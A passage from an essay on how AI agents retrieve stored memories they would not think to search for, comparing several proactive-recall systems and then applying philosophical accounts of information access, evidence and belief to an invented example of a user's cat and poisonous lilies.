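Multiplying may not raise a low score enough for a record to be retrieved. In the invented example of the lily request, linking a commitment to the cat record would raise the record's score only from 0.428 to 0.428 × 1.3 = 0.556, far behind the third-placed record at 0.965. The cat record would need a W of about 1.25 to reach the top three. Real embeddings are usually less extreme, and in Groff's tests no record needed a W above 0.56 to come first. Groff also tried a variant that removes this limit by putting due records directly into the results.

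The tests used 48 invented dialogues in which a commitment came up early and something later made it relevant. In the 22 hard tasks, similarity search never put the commitment in the top five, while the new ranking did so 95.5% of the time. In 53 tasks, the system also never promoted a commitment that the user had already dealt with. But Groff built the ledger from the correct answers, and b is by definition 0 for a finished commitment, so this result is little evidence of how well the system would work with a ledger that a model has to maintain. The part that matches conditions to messages is weaker, since it relies on keywords and dates and recognised only 13 of 16 reworded messages.

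Groff's most useful finding may be that few of the dialogues were hard. The language model wrote them without seeing any similarity scores, yet the commitment ranked in the bottom half in only 17% of one batch and 29% of the next. Most situations that call for a memory apparently share some wording with it.

### Searching from imagined next steps

ProMemAgent anticipates the future when it stores a record. *Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes prospection-guided retrieval, which does this when a request arrives. A language model expands the user's goal into a short tree of likely next steps, and the system searches the store with each step and the original request. The model then revises the steps based on the results and the system searches again, until a round returns fewer than five new facts.

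In one example, a user asks whether to pre-order a newly announced game. The relevant facts are an overheating graphics card, money set aside for a trip, fees for a course, and a promise to finish another game first. None of these is about pre-ordering, but the model's steps include checking the price against the user's budget and deciding whether there is time to play. Searches based on those steps retrieve the savings rules and the unfinished games.

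Chopra and colleagues tested the method on 535 requests chosen because the needed facts had low similarity to them. The method found 72.3% of the facts, compared with 25.6% for the best of three existing memory systems. But searching with the request alone found 58%, so imagining next steps added about 14 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from retrieving more text, since the method retrieved about 35 facts per request and the simple search retrieved 20. The method found every needed fact for 32.6% of requests, and it used between four and five language model calls per request.

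The request still matters, because the model derives the steps from it. In the example of the cello in the taxi, a model that expands "I've arrived" might list paying the driver and collecting luggage, and the second step would make a good query.

### Following links from one record to another

The driver's memories often led to further memories. *RippleMem* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a version of this. It stores records of events with the people, places and times involved, and links records that have similar meanings or share these details. The system first uses the user's question to search for a few records. A model then decides whether something is missing. If so, it describes the missing piece and picks records to start from, and the system searches the records linked to those.

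Suppose a user asks about a dinner plan, and the guest's dietary restriction is in a different record. A search using only the question might find just the plan, but the guest's name links the two records. RippleMem, which follows such links, answered 87.14% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, compared with 83.83% for the best alternative. Without the link-following step, it scored 83.12%. On another benchmark, it did particularly well on questions that draw on several sessions, scoring 78.20% against 60.92% for one strong rival.

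These benchmarks consist of questions about past conversations, so their scores don't measure how well links work when nobody has asked about the past. The system also follows links only after the model detects that something is missing, and nothing in the first results for the lily request indicates a gap.

### Leaving facts in view

The remaining option is to leave out the search. InMind did this with an always-visible profile, which performed far better than the search methods it was tested against. ProMemAgent does something similar on a small scale: its decision model always receives a description of the user's habits, preferences and background. Removing that description lowered F1 by 5.1 points in the version with real video and audio, mainly because the assistant missed more needs. The benefit was modest, but the description covered only stable facts about the user, and most of the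 needs in the test came from particular events.

### What still acts as a query

All the designs that select records still compare the current situation with something in storage. They differ in what they compare, and so in what the cat record would need in order to be selected.

| Design | What it compares | When the lily request would bring up the cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProMemAgent | The current scene with cues written earlier | If the model thought of flowers when it stored the record |
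| Memory That Looks Forward | The message and date with open commitments | If the ledger had an entry such as "check that new plants are safe for the cat" |
| Prospection-guided retrieval | Imagined next steps with records | If one step was to check for pets |
| RippleMem | The request with records, then records with their neighbours | If the cat was linked to a dinner or table record, and the model looked further |
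| Always-visible memory | Nothing before the model reads the text | If someone had chosen to include the cat |

ProMemAgent and prospection-guided retrieval both let a model use bridging knowledge before the search, but at different times. ProMemAgent uses it when storing the record about the cat, so its model has to guess, perhaps months ahead, that lilies might come up. Prospection-guided retrieval waits until the request arrives, when a model can guess from the mention of lilies that there might be a cat. The second guess is probably easier, because a flower on a dinner table can harm only a limited number of animals. But the guess at storage time can draw on details of the original conversation, and it requires no extra work while the user is waiting for an answer.

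Groff's ledger and RippleMem's links don't require a guess about lilies, but they depend more on what users happen to have said. The ledger can only bring up commitments users have expressed, and keeping a cat isn't normally a commitment. RippleMem might find the cat if the user once mentioned that it knocked a vase off the dining table. That remark would link the cat to the table without anyone having to know that lilies are poisonous.

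An agent could combine several of these methods. Groff recommends running the ledger all the time and imagining next steps only when the ledger finds nothing. For the lilies, no commitment would be due, so the agent would at least make a second attempt. This would work less well if the request matched an unrelated commitment about the dinner, because the agent then wouldn't imagine the next steps.

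### The price of unprompted recall

Memories that arise without a search can be unwelcome. In people with post-traumatic stress disorder, they can bring back upsetting details of the trauma. An agent's false alarms are usually milder, but they can be frequent. GPT-5.2, for example, gave many unnecessary warnings in TriggerBench. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 with the full history offered unneeded help in 24.0% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 4.3% for ProMemAgent. Even the lower rate could be tiresome, since an assistant that considered speaking 100 times a day when no help was needed would interrupt about four times. Ordinary moments are probably easier to judge than the test cases, though, because the researchers designed those to look like occasions for help.

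Tracking what the user has already dealt with prevents many false alarms. When Xu and colleagues removed the links between events and their later developments, ProMemAgent's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 14.7%.

Retrieving more records also takes up space in the context window and can distract the model. ProMemAgent's F1 score rose at first as the researchers let it retrieve more events through cues, but beyond a certain number, extra events helped little and sometimes lowered the score. This loosely parallels Vannucci and colleagues' finding that a few cues evoke more memories in people than many cues do, although the extra cues in their study reduced how much people remembered, not how well they used it.

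Privacy is another problem, particularly for systems that record daily life. ProMemAgent's video and audio would include bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people about a voice assistant that would remember conversations for them. Of these, 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy, but 32 said they would or might accept an assistant that listened with consent.

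REMORA is such an assistant, designed partly for people with memory problems. A poor answer to a user's question does little harm because the user can ignore it and ask again. An unrequested reminder interrupts a conversation, so REMORA offers one only if it can infer a clear need from the conversation, its search returns usable evidence, and the reminder is neither redundant nor sensitive. Jawaid and colleagues would rather it speak too seldom than too often, but they have not yet measured how many useful reminders this policy suppresses.

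The first condition brings back the original problem, since a conversation about centrepieces gives REMORA no obvious reason to search for cats. If it stays silent, the user can't tell whether it found nothing relevant or didn't search.

None of the conditions takes account of how much is at stake. If p is the probability that a reminder is needed, B the benefit of giving it when it is, and C the cost of interrupting when it isn't, then the assistant should speak when

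p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

If a reminder about oat milk does twice as much good as a needless interruption does harm, the assistant should speak when it is more than one-third sure the reminder is needed. If preventing a cat from being poisoned by lilies does 100 times as much good as an interruption does harm, the assistant should speak when it is more than about 1% sure. A single strict threshold would therefore work much better for the oat milk reminder than for the lily warning.

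REMORA's rule about sensitive information can also conflict with safety. REMORA doesn't volunteer a memory aloud if it concerns someone other than the user, because other people may be listening. If a friend once mentioned a nut allergy and is now coming to dinner, the assistant might therefore say nothing while the user plans to serve macarons. Showing the reminder on the user's phone would keep others from hearing about the allergy, but the assistant would still be using something the friend had said in another conversation.

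## Whether a memory the agent would never search for is accessible

Suppose none of these methods retrieves the record of the cat. The record is intact, but when the user asks about lilies, the agent recommends them. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether the agent had access to the record, because "accessible" can mean at least three things.

### Three criteria

Write search(q, M) for the records that come back when the agent searches its store M with the query q. A record r might count as accessible under any of these criteria:

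1. *Possible query*: the agent is able to send some query q for which r is in search(q, M).
2. *Would surface*: in its present situation, the agent would send such a query, or r would reach its context window in some other way.
3. *Relative*: r is never simply accessible or inaccessible. It is accessible relative to an *elicitation condition*, meaning a particular question or choice, if the agent would bring r into use on facing that question or choice.

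A record the agent would never search for can still surface, for example through an always-visible profile or a search that the software runs automatically. People can also recall memories involuntarily.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so identical copies of an agent may search for different things. "Would search" therefore has to mean "would usually search" or be stated as a rate. If 3 of 20 copies respond to the lily request by searching for pets, and that search always finds the record of the cat, then 15% of the copies retrieve it. Whether the record counts as accessible depends on the minimum rate chosen.

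The possible-query criterion fits how people talk about libraries, where readers have access to a book even if none of them will ever think to ask for it. It also makes access stable, since the record doesn't become inaccessible whenever the conversation turns from pets to flowers. It is the right criterion for privacy, because a user who worries that an assistant might repeat a medical detail needs to know whether any query, however unlikely, would retrieve it.

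The would-surface criterion better explains what the agent does. The agent's advice about lilies looks careless if it had access to the cat record, but is what one would expect if it didn't. A cat owner who relies on the agent also cares about what it will bring up, not what it could bring up with the right search.

The relative criterion judges whether a record is accessible for a given request, since the agent can use the record when the user asks about cats but fails to use it when the user asks about lilies. Calling the record simply accessible or inaccessible seems bound to be wrong in one of these cases. The would-surface criterion gives the same answers in both cases, and amounts to the relative criterion applied to the present request. But it leaves out what the agent would do if the next question were about pets, which is also a fact about the agent now.

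### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019) develop the relative criterion in *Fragmentation and information access*, beginning with the example of a phone book. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which sort entries by number rather than by name. A hacker who wanted to trick the person at some number could find that person's name at once, instead of going through hundreds of pages of an ordinary phone book. Both books contain the same information, but each makes it accessible, meaning immediately available, for a different purpose. An embedding index also does a kind of sorting, by resemblance.

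Human memory works this way too. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. If someone asks him who lives in apartment 23-H, he groans and says he knows this, but he can't answer. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says she lives in 23-H. So he could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

A third example is the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt". Most people need some time to think of "dreamt", although they have long known how to spell it. If someone had told them the answer beforehand, they might have thought, "I knew that already." Elga and Rayo suggest that solving the puzzle makes old information accessible for a new purpose.

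They describe such cases with an *access table*, which lists elicitation conditions and the information accessible relative to each. Here is one, abridged like theirs, for an agent that writes its own queries and has the four invented records from the first section.

| Elicitation condition | What the agent can bring into use |
| --- | --- |
| The user asks whether they keep a cat | The user keeps a cat |
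| The user asks what to buy at the pet shop | The user keeps a cat |
| The user asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece | The dinner, the table and the tablecloths |
| The user asks about lilies, and the agent's instructions say to check for pets before recommending plants | All four records, because the agent searches twice |

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) has a similar table for someone stuck on the "dreamt" puzzle, with one row for when the word "dreamt" is salient to the person and another for when it isn't. The mention of a cat in the user's question plays the same role here as the salience of "dreamt" in that table.

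Calling the cat record partly accessible, or accessible to some degree, leaves out when the agent can access it. Consider a confused witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but describes a fat man with no beard when she helps an artist draw the culprit. A second witness does the reverse. Elga and Rayo's tables can distinguish the two witnesses, but a measure of confusion can't, because both are equally confused. Similarly, one agent might remember the cat when its user books a holiday but not when its user buys flowers, and another might do the opposite. Only the first would be likely to recommend lilies, but a single number would hide this difference if both agents had the same overall rate.

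### How finely to divide the conditions

A table with a separate row for every sentence a user might type would never be wrong, but it would only list what the agent does. It would not explain that behavior or predict the response to a sentence that wasn't on the list. Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions should be fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. They leave open whether each subject has one correct table or whether theorists should simply prefer the most useful tables.

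For the agent, "the user asks for advice" would be too coarse, because it covers both the pet shop and the lilies. Rows that distinguish requests about animals from requests about the dinner would do much better. In the invented example the pattern is exact. Take a query with the vector (x, y), where x again stands for animals and y for dinners and flowers. The cat record (4, 1) and the tablecloth record (1, 4) have the same length, so the cat has the higher cosine when

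4x + y > x + 4y, which is the same as x > y

With k = 3, the search leaves out only the lowest-ranked of the four records. When x is larger, the tablecloths rank below the cat, so the search returns the cat. When y is larger, the other three records all rank above the cat, so the search leaves it out. The two rows therefore cover infinitely many queries.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, would find this inadequate. He criticises a wider family of theories that divide beliefs into fragments, each of which guides behaviour only when it is active. If "active" means "guiding behaviour", he objects, the theory amounts to the claim that people act on a belief when they act on it. A more informative theory requires discovering what causes a belief to guide behaviour. For instance, someone might recall the capital of Oregon on seeing "Sal_", but not without a cue. Norby argues that once psychologists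 have discovered such conditions, describing beliefs as fragmented adds nothing to the explanation.

He is right that an access table doesn't explain why the agent missed the cat. The vectors, the ranking rule and the model's choice of query explain it. But the rule x > y still specifies which information is accessible under which conditions, so finding the mechanism has confirmed that access is relative. Elga and Rayo intend their tables for comparing creatures that work very differently inside, such as Jack and a language agent, not for describing mechanisms.

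*Comments on Elga and Rayo* (Egan 2021) raises the related worry that some table will always fit what a subject does, and often several will, especially if the subject's values can also vary between situations. An agent that recommends lilies might have no access to the cat record, or it might have read the record and given the cat's safety no weight. Such explanations can be hard to tell apart in people, but an agent's developer can check whether the record reached the context window, which rules out many of the tables that would otherwise fit.

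*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* goes further and argues that we can explain limited access entirely by how a system processes its representations. In an example it takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, one component of a machine computes whether a number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. Together, their results determine whether the sum is even, but the machine can't act on that until someone adds a third component to combine them. Similarly, when an agent searches with the user's own words, nothing combines the cat record with the model's knowledge of lilies before the search.

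The same paper identifies a problem for Elga and Rayo's tables. The tables treat the information in each row as coherent, so an agent with access to both facts in some condition should also have access to the conclusion that lilies are dangerous in this home. But a model can have both facts and miss the conclusion, as GPT-5-mini sometimes did in InMind's control. A table for an agent should therefore list the records the agent can use in each condition, without assuming that the agent will see everything that follows from them.

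### Evidence the agent had

Whether the agent's advice was at least reasonable depends on what evidence it had, and philosophers disagree about what counts as having evidence. *Evidentialism* holds that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* tests this view with the example of someone who learned fifteen years ago that a certain newscaster is unreliable. The memory is still stored, but the person can't recall it and reasonably assumes that this newscaster is like most others. If all stored information counts as evidence the person has, the assumption is unjustified, even though the person couldn't discover the mistake by reflection.

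Richard Feldman rejected such a broad view in 1988. He held that stored information is available as evidence only if the person is currently thinking of it (Perrine 2018, *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*). On this view, recommending lilies was reasonable, since nothing about a cat was in the context window. But the view also excludes any information the agent could access but hasn't yet. Perrine objects that people know many things during dreamless sleep, such as which country they live in, and that on Feldman's view most of this knowledge would lack justification.

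Kevin McCain's view is a compromise that closely resembles the relative criterion. He treats having evidence as a relation between a person, a piece of information and a question. Stored information counts as evidence on whether a claim is true if the person is aware of it, or is disposed to bring it to mind when reflecting on that question. By this standard, the agent has the cat record as evidence on whether the user keeps a pet, but not on whether lilies would suit the table.

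Perrine offers a counterexample to McCain: a prejudiced scholar whose own published studies support a conclusion. When the scholar thinks about why the conclusion is true, only his prejudices come to mind, yet he could summarise the studies if someone asked. Perrine finds it very implausible that the studies aren't part of his evidence. This is a good case for something weaker than the would-surface criterion, but the scholar needs only a request to explain his research, which is on the topic he is already thinking about, whereas the agent would need to change topic from flowers to pets.

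If McCain's view is roughly right, the agent didn't ignore evidence it had, but it can still have gone wrong in another way. Egan gives the example of someone who has promised to collect the children from school but doesn't have the promise in mind. Staying at work may be the best choice given the information the person is using, but the person *should* have been using the promise. An access table describes what an agent can use in each condition, but deciding what it ought to be able to use requires a further judgement.

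### Stored beliefs and conclusions not yet drawn

To give the right advice, the agent needs both the cat record and the conclusion that lilies are dangerous in this home, but only the record is in the store. In a 1994 paper that Elga and Rayo cite, the philosopher Robert Audi describes a *dispositional belief* as one that a person already holds in memory, such as the year of a friend's wedding. He contrasts this with a mere *disposition to believe*, which a person has if they would form the belief on considering the matter, as most people would with the claim that 98 is less than 1,007. The cat record is a candidate for a dispositional belief. The agent is at most disposed to believe the conclusion about lilies, and no query could return it.

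Elga and Rayo deliberately ignore this difference in their tables. They borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, who notes that some book buyers care only that a book arrives quickly, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it to order. Ignoring the difference is often good enough for predicting behaviour, but the difference matters when the question is whether an agent has access to what it has stored. For example, a model that warns every user about the danger of lilies to cats may never have found the record that a particular user has a cat.

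### Information that is there when needed

The best-known philosophical example of external memory is Otto's notebook, from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he learns. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook.

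They don't think just any stored text would do. Four things make Otto's case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information would be relevant.
- The information is directly available without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads.
- He consciously endorsed it in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers doubt whether past endorsement is necessary for belief, but they consider the other three criteria crucial. They say it matters most that the information is "easily available when the subject needs it", and that there might be a problem if Otto often lacked it when it would be useful. Inga's friend Lucy has a weak connection to her own memory, but they say she still has the belief as long as she can get at the information. They would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle for it with mixed results, or needed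 a psychotherapist's help.

An agent whose software searches before every answer consults its store even more regularly than Otto consults his notebook, but it can still fail to find what it needs. Otto's example doesn't show this problem because his question names the museum, which tells him what to look up. Suppose his notebook also says that his sister keeps a cat. Some flowers are poisonous to cats, but if he goes out to buy her flowers, he has no more reason than the agent to look under "cat". The information isn't available when he needs it, even though the notebook is in his pocket and easy to read.

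Clark and Chalmers require only that information be available in *most* relevant situations, so one failure needn't matter. Suppose the user's cat is relevant to ten kinds of request, and seven of them mention pets and retrieve the record. By this standard, the agent may well count as believing that the user keeps a cat, even though it can't access that belief when the subject is flowers. If only one of the ten retrieved the record, the case for attributing the belief to the agent would be much weaker.

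Human memory can't be perfectly available either, and *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) argues that some failures of recall are worth accepting. People can think about only a few things at once, and they store far too much to search all of it before each decision. They therefore search only part of their memory, which works better than chance only if related items are stored together. As a result, they often miss connections between items stored apart. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no growth. They seem to have stored the first fact under contamination and the second under theory, and didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

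Another of Cherniak's examples is even closer to the lilies example. Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he holds a lit match nearby and looks in. He knows that flames ignite petrol, but he needs light and is thinking of the match only as a source of light. Cherniak considers the reply that Smith doesn't believe in the danger at that moment. He argues that if we said this every time someone failed to act on a belief, we would have to describe ordinary forgetful people as constantly changing their minds. This is a strong argument that the belief remains in Smith's memory, but not that he has access to it while he is looking for light.

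Cherniak also asks how anyone can choose to recall a particular item without already having it in mind. Li and colleagues raised the same difficulty about searching agents. David Hume, noticing how readily useful ideas come to mind, called the ability "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Cherniak thinks the ability can be explained by storing related items together, which lets a person search a promising area without knowing what is in it. An agent can do this too if the cat is filed under "household safety" or the agent has learned to look there. But no filing system can put every item next to every other, and Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality". A missed record therefore does not by itself show that an agent's memory is badly designed. A developer would have to compare the harm from missed records with the extra work of searching more widely.

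### Hard cases

The three criteria come apart most clearly in unusual cases.

| Case | Possible query | Would surface | Relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A safe, for someone who doesn't know the combination | Accessible | Not accessible | Accessible given the combination |
| A person who remembers only when prompted | Accessible | Only when a prompt is coming | Accessible given the prompt |
| A small store that the agent could read in full | Accessible | Only if the agent would read it | Accessible given a reason to open the store |
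| A query that hits the record by chance | Accessible | Accessible this time | Depends on how broadly we describe the condition |
| A record that only one wording of the request retrieves | Accessible, if the agent can write queries | Accessible with that wording | Accessible given that wording |

The safe is the most awkward case for the possible-query criterion. If the combination is three numbers from 0 to 99, there are 1,000,000 possibilities. A burglar can dial any of them, including the right one, but we wouldn't say the burglar has access to the money. Similarly, an agent can write the query "does the user keep a cat?" but may have nothing that would lead it to write it.

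A stored record is usually easier to find than the combination to a safe, because many different queries will retrieve it. An agent that knows lilies can poison animals also has a reason to try one of those queries, just as a burglar has a reason to try the owner's birthday. A defender of the possible-query criterion could therefore count only queries that the agent has some reason to send. This is the most plausible version of the view, and it makes the record about the cat accessible to any model that knows about lilies and has a search tool. But an agent can have a reason to search and still not do it, so the revised criterion is useful for deciding whether to blame the agent for not looking, and much less useful for predicting whether it will look.

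Cases of people who need prompting can support the opposite view. Perrine describes Hal, whose disabilities prevent him from following a train of thought. If someone asks Hal where his sister lives, he remembers his visits and answers that she lives in Nashville. It seems wrong to say that he doesn't know this when nobody is asking. Perrine also discusses a more extreme case from McCain, in which Sara has a memory that it rained on a particular day when she was three, but could recall it only after years of training and therapy. McCain denies that this memory is evidence she has now. A simple question is enough to prompt Hal's memory, but nothing in Sara's ordinary life would prompt hers. Only the relative criterion records this difference, since the possible-query criterion, taken literally, treats the two alike, and so does the would-surface criterion while nobody is asking Hal anything.

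Cherniak allows that a simple enough mind with a fast enough search could check everything it had stored, even though people can't. An agent with only four records doesn't have to guess what to search for, because it can open them all without knowing what any of them is about. This is a real ability, and it would be odd to deny that someone has access to a list in their pocket because they haven't taken it out. Still, something has to prompt the agent to open the store. Clark and Chalmers say that the contents of a personal organiser would count less clearly among their beliefs if they often acted without checking it. The agent also can't read everything once the store outgrows its context window, so a record can lose this kind of accessibility even though the record hasn't changed.

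A search can also find a record by chance. Suppose the record says "the user keeps a cat called Lily". The agent runs a keyword search for "lily", hoping to find the user's taste in flowers, gets the cat, and warns the user that lilies are poisonous to cats. The would-surface criterion counts the record as accessible because it surfaced, but this seems to give the agent too much credit. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers a helpful definition, on which a system has access to information in a condition, for the purpose of some behaviour, if in that condition it is disposed to make the behaviour *depend* on the information. If the cat were called Max, the user would still have a cat, but the agent would give no warning, so the warning depends on the cat's name as well as on its existence. The record is therefore accessible relative to the condition "a user with a cat called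 Lily asks about lilies", but not relative to "a cat owner asks about lilies", which is the condition most people would care about.

In the last case, the user unknowingly determines what the agent can reach. Many systems use the user's message as the search query. Suppose the lily request has the invented vector (1, 5), as before, but "would lilies survive on the table with the animals around?" has the vector (4, 3). The second message retrieves the record about the cat because its first number is larger. The agent and its store are the same in both cases, and the agent has no search tool of its own. Under the possible-query criterion, the record is accessible to this agent only if we count queries that must come from the user.

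If slight changes in wording determine whether the agent retrieves a record, a developer shouldn't put much weight on one test message. It is better to describe the condition more broadly and report a rate, such as how often the agent retrieves the record of the cat across a hundred ways of asking about flowers. A high rate would mean that the agent can usually find the record when a cat owner asks about flowers, while a low rate would mean that its successes depend on the user's wording.

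### What each side has to give up

The disagreement comes down to four claims that can't all be true:

1. When the user asks directly about cats, the agent has access to the cat record.
2. When the user asks about lilies, the agent is not able to bring the record into use.
3. An agent has access to a record only if it is able to bring the record into use from its present situation.
4. Whether an agent has access to a record doesn't depend on what the user has just asked.

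The first and fourth claims together imply that the agent has access to the record during the lily request. The third then implies that the agent can bring the record into use, which contradicts the second.

Someone who prefers the possible-query criterion will probably reject the second claim and say that the agent is able to use the record because it could send a suitable query. In that sense of "able", the burglar is also able to open the safe, unless they add that the agent must have a reason to send the query. They could instead reject the third claim, but then an agent could have access to a record without being able to use it. A sceptic might reject the first claim on the ground that the agent depended entirely on the user's question. By that reasoning, people would lack access to their memory of France's capital whenever they needed someone to ask them for it.

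The would-surface and relative criteria both reject the fourth claim. On the would-surface criterion, the agent gains and loses access as the conversation changes. Elga and Rayo discuss a similar view, on which Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H only once someone has asked about her. They reply that something already in Jack must explain why he answers so quickly. If this is a memory, a full description of Jack has to include which questions would bring it back, and so it describes his memory relative to conditions. The relative criterion includes these conditions from the start. Its drawback is that "does the agent have access to its memory?" has no answer until someone specifies a purpose.

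The fourth claim is the easiest to give up. There is no good reason to expect it to hold for access, since it doesn't hold for people or phone books. It sounds obvious because it is true of storage. When someone calls a record accessible without naming a condition, the charitable reading is usually that the agent can use it where it would matter. Under that reading, the cat record is not accessible to an agent that never searches for pets when a user asks about flowers.

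An agent that never searches for the cat in response to the lily request may readily do so when the user plans a holiday. But "never" can also mean that no request the agent will realistically receive would lead it to search for the record. Such a record is in the same position as Sara's memory of the rain. Some query would still return it, which matters for privacy, but it has no practical use to the agent.

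### Belief and access consciousness

A row in an access table doesn't by itself establish belief or access consciousness. Elga and Rayo consider, but don't endorse, the suggestion that someone believes whatever they have access to in at least one condition. Norby explains why this standard would be too low. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, someone who knows the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. They act as if the tooth were gold in that conversation, without believing it. Similarly, an agent might store "the user owns a dragon" during a game and use the record whenever the game resumes.

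Elga and Rayo instead suggest that a subject has a belief if its table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with it. Others put more weight on what is stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reject dispositional accounts of belief and argue that to believe something is to stand in the right relation to a structured mental representation. On such a view, a stored sentence could count as a belief even if it was rarely retrieved, provided that the agent acquired, kept and revised it in the right ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise allows that some stored beliefs are easier to access than others, and that retrieval varies with the prompt. On either approach, the agent's failure to retrieve the memory of the cat for the lily request is therefore weak evidence against the belief.

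Access consciousness has a stricter requirement than belief. What the agent would do if the user asked about pets helps to show whether it believes that the user has a cat, but it doesn't make the record poised for use during the lily request. Clark and Chalmers similarly separate belief from consciousness. They argue that Otto's beliefs extend to his notebook, but allow that his experiences may depend only on what is inside him.

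An agent can also have access to a content it doesn't believe. Suppose that a search brings "the user owns a dragon" into the context window, and the model reasons that the remark belongs to a game. The content is then available for reasoning and speech, so on Block's definition it could be access conscious, although the agent doesn't believe it. In the cat example, the agent may believe throughout the conversation that the user keeps a cat but lack access to that content, and so still recommend the lilies.
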